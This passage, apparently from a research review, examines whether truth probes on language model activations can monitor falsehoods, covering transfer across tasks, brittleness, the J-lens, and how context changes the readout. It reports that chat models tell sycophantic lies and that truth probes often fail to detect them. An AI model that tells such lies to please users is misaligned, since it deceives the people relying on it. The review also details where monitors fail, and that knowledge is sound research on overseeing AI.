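Poulis and colleagues used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements that take different amounts of work to check. They took the first three from Marks and Tegmark and built the other six. The model received each statement by itself, and the researchers trained a separate probe at every layer on the activation at the final full stop. They also ran versions that asked the model to judge the statement, which changed the truth directions. The last column below gives the share of variation among a task's activations that lies along its truth direction at layer 25 of 32.

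| Task | Example | What checking it takes | Share along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | One fact | 17.0% |
| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | One fact and "not" | 13.6% |
| F2 | A single sentence stating that Paris is in France and Dortmund in Germany | Two facts | 29.3% |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Two facts, or counting to two | 3.3% |
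| F4 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Counting over five cities | 1.1% |
| F5 | Like F4, but stating how many cities on the list are in Germany and how many in Greece | Two counts over six cities | 1.1% |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52. | One operation | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Two operations | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. | Three operations | 0.5% |

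For F0 to F3, probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in the early to middle layers, starting at layer 4 for F0. Separating arithmetic statements took more layers. At layer 12, a probe on single sums reached an AUROC of only about 0.65. By layer 25, true and false sums could be separated well, even though the false answers were off by at most 10. True and false equations with two or three operations were still largely mixed together at that layer.

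The same single-sum probe also averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, though its training data included no statements about cities. "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France" have almost no wording in common, so this transfer is some of the best evidence that models compute a shared correctness signal without being asked. Transfer was weaker for a probe trained on two-operation equations.

The signal breaks down when statements require counting. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, barely above chance, while a probe trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about the truth of F4 statements, but the F3 direction missed nearly all of it. Geographical knowledge cannot explain the difference, because all the factual tasks draw on the same knowledge. The problem probably doesn't arise in F3 because the model can check whether both cities are in France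 without counting. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, performance dropped at three cities and fell little further at four or five.

When a model only reads a statement, it thus retrieves stored facts much more readily than it works out results that take several steps. A plausible reason is that it has a fixed number of layers in which to process the full stop. To check F4, it has to find each city's country, compare it with Germany, keep a count and compare the count with "exactly 2", without writing out any of these steps. There is little need for them when the model only has to read the sentence.

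The boundary at three cities comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable and may count further while reading, but these results can't show how much further. The 0.82 on F4 may also be too high, since Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that surface features such as statement length helped. Such features can matter a lot. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that used only wording correctly classified 99% of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", presumably because large numbers tend to come first when the statement is true. The same kind of classifier scored 46% on city statements.

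### Does the signal survive unfamiliar wording?

All of these statements are short, correctly spelled English sentences of a type that is common in training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested what happens when the content stays the same but the text becomes less familiar. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which reverses their truth. As a measure of unfamiliarity they used perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is:

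$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

If a model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

They refitted the probe on each altered version, so a lower score means that the activations themselves separated true from false less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and the scores fell as perplexity rose. Scores also fell for exam questions, science questions and common misconceptions, and to some degree in nearly all of the ten models. Larger models did not hold up better. With non-linear probes, the decline was steepest in the 70B Llama model and shallowest in a 4B Gemma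 model. The decline was also about as steep for exam questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true. Their results show that a model's assessment gets worse when the text is unusual, but this could happen even if the probe detects truth rather than familiarity. People who have to decipher typos also miss more factual errors, although they are still judging whether the statements are true.

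Retraining a probe on each new set of statements cannot settle whether it detects truth or only familiar text. For example, non-linear probes worked as well on negated statements as on the originals, but a probe retrained on the negations could achieve this by treating unlikely wording as a sign of truth. Probes tested without retraining are more informative. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth correlates with the text's log probability at 0.95 for statements about Spanish words and at −0.89 for their negations, so a probe for likely text would get one of these sets backwards. Marks and Tegmark obtained accuracies of 97% and 99% on the two sets with probes trained on other topics. On simple statements, the signal is therefore more than familiarity.

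The results on translated statements also suggest that familiarity alone is not the explanation. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, but it reduced the probe's AUROC more than other changes with a similar effect on perplexity. The stored facts may be tied to English phrasing, or the machine translation may have damaged some statements. Either way, a monitor that works on clean English would need separate tests on other languages and on messy text.

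### What is true and what sounds true

A model could represent truth well and still answer according to what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in training) of two open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. Their prompt listed obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", with the correct labels. It ended with a surprising claim for the model to label, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true.

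This is label aliasing inside a prompt. The examples fit both the rule "say whether it is true" and the rule "say whether it sounds true", so only the surprising claim shows which rule the model is following. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between the two rules rather than moving steadily towards truth. A related test, in which the answers in the examples happened to run 1, 2, 3, shows how abrupt such switches can be. OLMo3-32B solved the next subtraction problem 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion. When the model failed, it continued the pattern and answered 4.

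Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so the switches were not ordinary noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that the model learned earlier. However, they asked the model for true-or-false judgements and measured the probabilities of its answers, not its activations. Truth may have remained decodable at every checkpoint while its influence on the answer varied. No published work appears to have run truth probes across these checkpoints, so a developer has no good reason to assume that a probe validated on one checkpoint will behave the same way on the next.

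### One truth direction or many?

If every topic had its own truth direction, a probe would only work on the topics in its training data. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave the model questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions, such as two sets of trivia questions with a similarity above 0.7, were also the pairs where probes transferred well. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities across five models and three benchmarks. No two correctness directions had a similarity above 0.31, and most similarities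 were within 0.17 of zero.

Both studies concern answers to questions, not statements that a model merely reads, so they bear only indirectly on unrequested assessment. Their findings still conflict with the success of the single-sum probe on cities. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sets of findings by proposing that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality. On their account, some directions work for nearly all kinds of truth, some for a few related kinds and some for only one, and a probe trained on one kind of truth picks up a mixture of these directions.

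The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of claim: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each claim, except the ethical ones, appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so the model was processing words attributed to itself after a request for something true. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on claims made under an instruction to act dishonestly. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each.

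Ying and colleagues also argue that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree. The activations in their 70B model have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially along fewer than 200 of them, so differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect any score. They therefore weight each dimension by how much the activations vary, using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

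$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose that activations had two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and that the probes were (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −24/26, or −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives 99.75/100.25, or 0.995, because nearly all the variation lies in the dimension on which the probes agree. In the real data, the ordinary cosine between the probes for definitional and empirical truth was near zero, even though a probe transferred from one to the other with an AUROC of 0.99. The weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

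That success is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, any probe that correlates with it must also do well. Still, the example shows that near-zero cosines, like those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, are weak evidence for separate notions of truth. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured are much stronger evidence, and the new formula does not explain them away.

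The disagreement is about what a probe trained on all the datasets has found. It could be a single signal that the model itself uses for all kinds of truth, or a sum of unrelated signals, each of which separates true from false statements in its own domain. Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven datasets worked about as well as the summed weights of seven separate probes, which favours the second explanation.

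Ying and colleagues looked for general directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from every activation, training another probe on what remained, and repeating the process. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few were also accurate in every domain. After removing these directions and some that were shared only within groups of domains, they still found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. This is good evidence for domain-specific directions but weaker evidence for general ones, because a sum of separate signals would also classify accurately in every domain that contributed to it.

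Steering experiments also suggest that the general truth direction is a sum of domain-specific ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to a factual question to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which gave the factual directions an advantage. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for changing behaviour. For a developer, it is probably safest to assume that a broad probe can work on the kinds of falsehood in its training data, but that its success there is little evidence that it will work on a new kind.

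### How post-training moves sycophancy away

Sycophancy is one way such a gap can arise. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues first asked the model exam questions in science, mathematics and medicine without context. They then repeated the questions, adding an introduction in which an invented expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted its reply as a sycophantic lie. The 70B model switched on 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been confident at first.

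The researchers then compared base models with their post-trained chat versions. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Probes trained directly on sycophancy still worked in chat models, so the information was still present but had moved to a direction that the ordinary truth probes largely missed. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same shift, but only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

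Post-trained models are also more sycophantic than base models, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain this. The evidence shows that both changes accompany post-training, but not that one causes the other. Even in the base models, a score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection. This matters for monitoring because developers deploy chat models, and a truth probe trained on simple facts is worst at detecting when those models are giving in to a user.

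### Truth as a by-product of compression

*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) offers an explanation of why training on text of mixed quality could lead a model to favour truth. A model that gives the next token a probability *P* can encode that token in −log₂ *P* bits, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Correct arithmetic follows a few compact rules, whereas random mistakes have no pattern and each takes extra bits to encode. The shortest description of a text containing both should therefore consist of the correct rules plus a list of exceptions. The correct rules lose this advantage if the mistakes follow a compact rule of their own.

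To test the idea, Krestnikov trained small transformers, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, on worked mathematics problems. In one version of the training data, half of the solutions contained a random error. In another, half followed a consistent false rule, such as calculating *a* × *b* as *a* × (*b* − 1). Krestnikov then tested whether the model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. After training with random errors, it preferred the correct solution in 83.1% of pairs, and in 66.7% when only a tenth of the training solutions were correct. After training with the consistent false rule, it preferred the correct solution in 47.2% to 52.6% of pairs, which is close to chance at every model size.

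In a revised version of the paper, Krestnikov identifies a flaw in this pairwise measure. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong answers. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, whereas the pairwise measure had given 77.6%. Models of 0.4 to 3.1 billion parameters gave the correct answer 54.5% to 56.8% after training on random errors, and about 50% after training on a consistent false rule.

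Krestnikov also withdrew three earlier claims: that the preference for truth grows with the length of the description the false system needs, that consistent errors push the model below chance, and that the effect appears at every size. The result depended on whether the model could predict which error would appear. When a single digit in the problem determined the error, the correct answer's share fell to 43–45%, possibly because the model became less confident in the correct answer. The revised paper therefore treats compression as an interpretation, not a measured result.

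The results support a narrower claim, that training leads a model to modestly favor truth over unpredictable errors, but not over a consistent falsehood that is equally common. When the false rule is more common, the model favors it. With 60% false solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and with 80% it did so in 90%.

These experiments measured which answers a model favours and did not probe its activations, so they cannot show that compression creates a truth direction. The closest evidence for that is still the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, where "true" means the most frequent answer. Neither account explains why a model would mark a widespread, internally consistent falsehood as false, so a probe for truth may well fail on popular myths or sustained propaganda, even if it is almost perfect on statements about the locations of cities.

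## What changes inside the model when it is asked to judge?

A model that reads a simple false statement usually carries information that the statement is false before anyone asks. If someone then asks "Is this correct?", the model may work out something new, or it may only prepare what it already has for use in an answer. Recent experiments show signs of both. They also show that a probe meant to detect the model's judgment can easily pick up the word that will express it instead.

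### Before and after the question

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the request for a judgment at the end of the prompt and read the model's activations before and after it. Each prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, followed by "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The questions covered school mathematics, science, trivia and general exam knowledge, and the same model had written the proposed answers earlier. The main results come from 14 pairings of a model with a question set, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

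Jang and colleagues used the difference between the model's average final-layer activations for correct and incorrect answers as a probe. They trained a new probe at each position and also applied the probe from the first position to the other two without retraining it.

| Position | AUROC, new probe | AUROC, probe from the first position |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the proposed answer | 0.741 | 0.741 |
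| End of the question | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Just before the model's verdict | 0.818 | 0.730 |

Before the model was asked to judge, the probe ranked an incorrect answer above a correct one in about 26 of 100 pairs. A new probe, trained on activations from just before the verdict, made this error in about 18. The score rose in all 14 combinations. But the original probe did slightly worse when applied just before the verdict without retraining, so the improvement lies along a different direction. Asking the model to judge would therefore not help a monitor trained on activations from before the request.

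Because the request to judge comes last, it cannot have influenced the first score. That score may still overstate how well the model had assessed its own answer. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe could beat chance by detecting hard questions, without any information about the particular answer. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues paired each question with one correct and one incorrect option, so the probe could not rely on difficulty. It reached 0.885, but they report this score only for the position after the request.

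The rise from 0.741 to 0.812 may also come from the extra tokens in the question rather than the task it sets. The model runs through all its layers again at each new token and can draw on what it computed at earlier positions, so it gets more chances to compare the proposed answer with what it learned in training. The same might happen if the added sentence asked for a translation. An unrelated request of the same length would separate the two explanations, but the study has no such control.

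The choice of layer is another problem. A model's last layers mainly prepare the next token, which after a proposed answer may be only a line break. A middle layer might have contained a better assessment at that position. Jang and colleagues compared layers only at the position just before the verdict, so they cannot rule this out. The request itself probably contributed at most the gain of about 0.07.

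Steering shows that the model uses information along this direction when it answers. Adding one standard deviation of the direction, three quarters of the way through the model, multiplied the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about eleven. When the model had to answer "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, the odds rose by a factor of 3.7, and by only 1.6 with the letters swapped. Random directions had essentially no effect. The effect of steering depended strongly on the required answer, which suggests that the direction contains more than the judgment.

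### Separating a judgment from its wording

When the question is "Is the proposed answer correct?", every correct answer calls for "Yes". This is another case of label aliasing, because a probe trained on these prompts may have learned to detect the upcoming "Yes" rather than correctness. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" instead. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, although the questions and proposed answers were the same.

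To repair the probe, they took the same input under two instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. The content cancels out, so what remains reflects the instruction. Across many inputs, most of these differences lay along a few directions, typically eight. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *E* and the original probe as *w*, the repaired probe is:

$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

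The term *EE*ᵀ*w* is the part of the probe that lies along the instruction-related directions, and the formula subtracts it. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, one for the judgment and one for the coming word:

| | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Incorrect answer | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe with weights (1, 2) gives correct answers a score of 3 and incorrect ones −3 under the first question. Under the second question the scores are −1 and 1, so the probe ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. The differences between the two columns are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which both lie along (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves a probe with weights (1, 0), which ranks the answers correctly under both questions.

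The real method worked nearly as well. Jang and colleagues estimated the matrix *E* without labels and, for each row of the table below, without using the instruction in that row. The original probe still needed labelled examples.

| Task and instruction | Model's own verdict | Original probe | Repaired probe | Probe trained on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
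| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Whether a response is safe, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The original probe tended to fail most where the model handled the negated question well. On trivia questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the negated question about as accurately as the ordinary one, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.174. On exam questions, the smaller Qwen model mostly failed to reverse its answers, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.733. One would expect this pattern if the probe was partly detecting the answer the model was about to give.

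The confusion arises late in the model. Halfway through the layers, the ordinary probe scored 0.786 under the plain question and 0.783 under the negated one. Nine tenths of the way through, the scores were 0.813 and 0.632. A developer who wants to read the model's judgment rather than its answer might therefore do better with a middle layer, though accuracy under the plain question would be slightly lower.

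Models sometimes contradicted themselves, such as by answering "Yes" to both "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?". For these cases, Jang and colleagues trained the probe on the model's own verdicts under the plain question, repaired it and applied it to activations under the negated question. It predicted the plain-question verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953. They conclude that the judgment stayed the same and only its expression failed. That is plausible, but training the probe on plain-question verdicts made it more likely to predict them.

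The repair is about as accurate as training on varied answer formats. Under the negated question, the repaired probe scored 0.802, and a probe trained on labelled examples with both letter codes scored 0.794, so the repair's main benefit is that it needs fewer labels. All these activations come after a request, so they show how a requested judgment differs from its wording, but not whether the model would have made the judgment unasked.

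### Reading a statement or preparing to answer it

Poulis and colleagues found that the truth directions for simple facts turned by almost 90 degrees when "Is the following correct?" came before the statement. This seems to show that asking for a judgment changes the assessment itself. Different phrasings of the question gave similar directions, so the shift was not due to one particular wording.

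The instructed prompt also had "Answer:" after the statement, though, and the controls separate the two changes:

| Before the statement | After the statement | Truth direction compared with the bare statement | Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Nearly at right angles for simple facts | Better |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Closely aligned | Not reported |
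| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth | About the same |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth | About the same |

Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop changed little, so the punctuation mark that the probe reads does not explain the shift. Removing the word "Answer" removed most of the shift. The prompt then contained only the question followed by the statement, and the probe read the statement's own full stop. The truth direction there was almost the same as when the model was not asked to judge. Much of the apparent effect of the request therefore arises at the point where the model has to produce an answer.

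An earlier instruction can in principle alter every activation on a statement, but in this test the truth direction at the end of the statement changed little. A probe that reads the user's text may therefore be less sensitive to whether an assessment was requested than one that reads the start of the reply. The test used one short question and simple synthetic statements, so the result may not hold for a long system prompt.

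Probes trained on bare statements transferred unevenly to the instructed prompts. Arithmetic probes lost some accuracy but still worked. Performance on simple facts dropped sharply at particular layers, and performance on statements that require counting was much worse throughout. These losses are better evidence of a real change than the right angles between probe directions, since probes with a near-zero cosine can still classify statements the same way.

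Asking the model to judge truth brought the truth directions of different tasks closer together. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe trained on single sums scored 0.96 on simple facts without a request and 1.0 with one. The probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly without a request but scored 0.96 with one. Prompts with irrelevant text and "Answer:" did not produce this gain, so extra tokens and an expected answer are not enough to explain it. This is the best evidence so far that a request to judge truth has its own effect, perhaps by making the model reduce different checks to a common verdict.

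Asking the model to judge does not always help, however. Probes transferred poorly to the counting tasks under every prompt, and with some instructions, true and false statements separated at a later layer. With the prompt "Is the following correct?", a probe trained and tested on equations with three operations scored only 0.59. The benefit also varied between model families. In the Gemma models, Poulis and colleagues found it mainly when they trained a probe on counting tasks and tested it on simple facts.

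### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only look for a property the researcher chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which instead lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. The team developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

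The method starts from a simple question: if someone nudged this activation slightly, how would the model's final layer change? The answer is a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of a number in the activation and a number in the final layer. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, and over the current token position and all later ones:

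$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s,\; u \ge s}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, and *z* is the residual stream at the final layer. The nudge happens at position *s*, and its effect appears at position *u*. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table and apply the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

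The matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> gives every token in the vocabulary a score, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability produces a ranked list of words.

The averaging is important because it mostly removes effects that occur in only one peculiar prompt. For example, a direction might make the word "past" more likely in many unrelated texts, whenever there is occasion to say it. An activation with a large component in that direction will then have "past" near the top of its list, even if the next word will be "walked".

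Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. The J-space consists of the activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. At any one position, the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

### Holding a thought in mind

To test whether instructions control the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on something else. When a model was told to think about citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list partway through the word "crookedly". When a model was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the list in some layers and "seven" in later ones. The copied sentence contained no trace of either task.

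Without any instruction, the target words almost never reached the top of the list, so the copied text does not produce them by itself. But mentioning a topic in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, had almost as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the topic barely reduced the effect, while calling the topic irrelevant to the task reduced it considerably. A word in the J-space can therefore reflect something in the prompt that nobody asked the model to consider.

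An instruction also seems to change the J-space without changing the rest of the model's representation. In one experiment, the model read JavaScript code after being told to imagine it was Python, and the word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded to this instruction but responded strongly to actual Python code. The same held for imagined changes of tense, part of speech and capitalization. At least for these properties, the model still represented the text accurately while adding the requested idea.

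### One passage, two questions

The paired-question experiment is the most relevant to unrequested assessment. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same short passage after asking it either to give the next word or to name a property of the passage, such as its tense.

In one example, the next word in the passage had to be an adjective. When asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", and no term for "adjective" appeared among the top ten lens words at any position in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and terms for "adjective" appeared in the top ten at three positions while it was still reading. A passage that called for the past tense gave a similar result. Four other examples covered dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. In the dialect example, the model continued a British text with "colour" when asked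 for the next word, although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions.

The model used the property under both questions, but the property's name entered the J-space mostly when the question asked for it. The property was not strictly unrequested under the first question, because the model needed it, though not its name, to predict the next word. The evidence consists of six illustrated examples, so it shows that this separation between using a property and having its name in the J-space can occur, but not how often.

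A request can bring an assessment into the J-space, but some assessments appear there without one. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "ERROR" appears when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. Words about testing and reactions to a user's message can also appear there.

### In use, or available for report

To find out when the model relies on these words, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them for others. For example, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage. They did the same with the character count of another text's lines, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

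| Task | Does the relevant word appear in the J-space? | Does swapping it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | No |
| Name the language | Yes | Yes, to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue a text with lines of the right length | No | No |
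| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes, from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes, at the most positions | Yes, from "F" to "S" |

The model needs the language or the line length in all of these tasks. It can evidently use this information without having it available to report. For example, it breaks lines at the right place while no number appears in the J-space. Conversely, "Spanish" appears there while the model continues the passage, but swapping it has no effect on the continuation. The results were consistent across eight passages for language and eleven for line length.

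The word "false" may appear in the J-space while a model translates a sentence, even if the falsehood has no influence on the translation. The model may also represent the falsehood and use it without the word appearing there.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest word directions at each position. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge whether sentences were grammatical and find answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step dropped to near zero, and its translation and summarization fell below the level of a smaller Claude model. Its performance in mathematics declined less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

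Sentiment classification survived the J-space ablation, although one might expect a judgment made on request to need the J-space. This counts against any simple rule that reports depend on the J-space and automatic processing does not. The task may have survived partly because the researchers spared any word the model was already likely to output, which would include the answer. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

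### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. In a scenario about blackmail, it showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Many judgments that matter for safety are more complex, such as "technically true but misleading", and no single token expresses them. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with directions for whole words, which recovered long words about as well as short ones. However, it sometimes showed the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

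The output is also an unstructured list of words. If "false" appeared while a model read a contract, the list would not show which clause was false, or whether the word referred to a clause at all. At some positions, the top words make no sense to a human reader. Researchers who choose which words to look for can easily read meaning into such a list, so a convincing study should choose the words in advance and count how often they appear in unrelated texts.

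The J-lens shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the model, and its developers don't know whether those layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to read it. Probes on Llama, a different model, separated simple true and false statements from layer 4 of 32. Early layers can therefore hold useful information, so an empty J-lens readout there would be weak evidence that the information is absent.

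Another objection is that the argument is partly circular, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so they should be expected to affect what it reports. The results on silent reasoning are harder to explain this way. When the model is asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, it answers 8 without writing "spider", and replacing "spider" with "ant" in its J-space changes the answer to 6. For 90 questions of this type, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of the unspoken step into its J-space part and the much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when they prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

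The paired-question experiment tested six properties that did not include truth, but the same design would work for it. A researcher could ask the model either to translate or to judge the sentence that follows, show it "The city of Riga is in Peru", and compare a truth probe with the J-lens at the full stop. If the probe worked equally well under both requests but "false" appeared in the J-lens only when the model was asked to judge, then the model would have represented the error during translation without having it ready to report.

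## Does the truth signal follow the world or the conversation?

Suppose a user gives a model a short story in which Paris is an Italian city. The sentence "Paris is in Italy" appears halfway through, and a truth probe reads the activation at its full stop. The sentence is false in the real world but true in the story. The probe needs to output "false" if a developer is using it to catch misinformation, but "true" if the developer is checking a summary of the story against the original.

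Both answers could be in the activation, because it depends on every earlier token. Most truth experiments put little or no text around their statements, so the two answers coincided. When researchers add more text, the probe's output often changes, and there are three ways to read such a change:

- The model's assessment of the real world has changed, so that it now treats Paris as an Italian city.
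- The signal follows what is true within the text, or for a character, while the model still represents where Paris really is.
- The probe's direction has changed its meaning, so that in this context it measures something other than truth.

Research on whether the truth signal follows the conversation began with small models. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained probes to recover facts about a described situation, such as whether a chest is empty or contains a key. The chest exists only in the text, so these probes could only detect what is true in the text.

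### How a premise changes the readout

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a truth probe's output for one sentence depends on the sentence before it. They used four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and two kinds of material. The first was school science, where a model may already have learned the answer in training. The second was claims about a picture the model could not see, so the text was the only evidence. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet".

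They compared five conditions:

- no premise
- a relevant premise that the text calls correct
- the same premise, but the text calls it incorrect
- an unrelated premise
- a premise made of random letters

The table gives the average probability of truth that one probe on Llama-2-7B assigned to the hypothesis. The probe's training data contained no premises. When the test data also contained no premises, the probe's average over all hypotheses was 0.50.

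| Premise | Science, supported | Science, contradicted | Picture, supported | Picture, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Relevant, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Calling the premise incorrect weakened its effect in the science questions, as it should, but made almost no difference in the picture descriptions. When the text said that "Four children are playing in some water" was an incorrect description, the model's activations still looked as if a claim like "The children are wet" were true. The probe clearly did not follow what the text asserted, though part of this result may come from the hypotheses themselves, since people can often guess the labels in this dataset without seeing the premise.

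Irrelevant premises also moved the readout. To measure by how much, Schouten and colleagues divided the shift they caused by the shift from the relevant premise:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|p(\text{hypothesis after irrelevant premise}) - p(\text{hypothesis alone})|}{|p(\text{hypothesis after relevant premise}) - p(\text{hypothesis alone})|}$$

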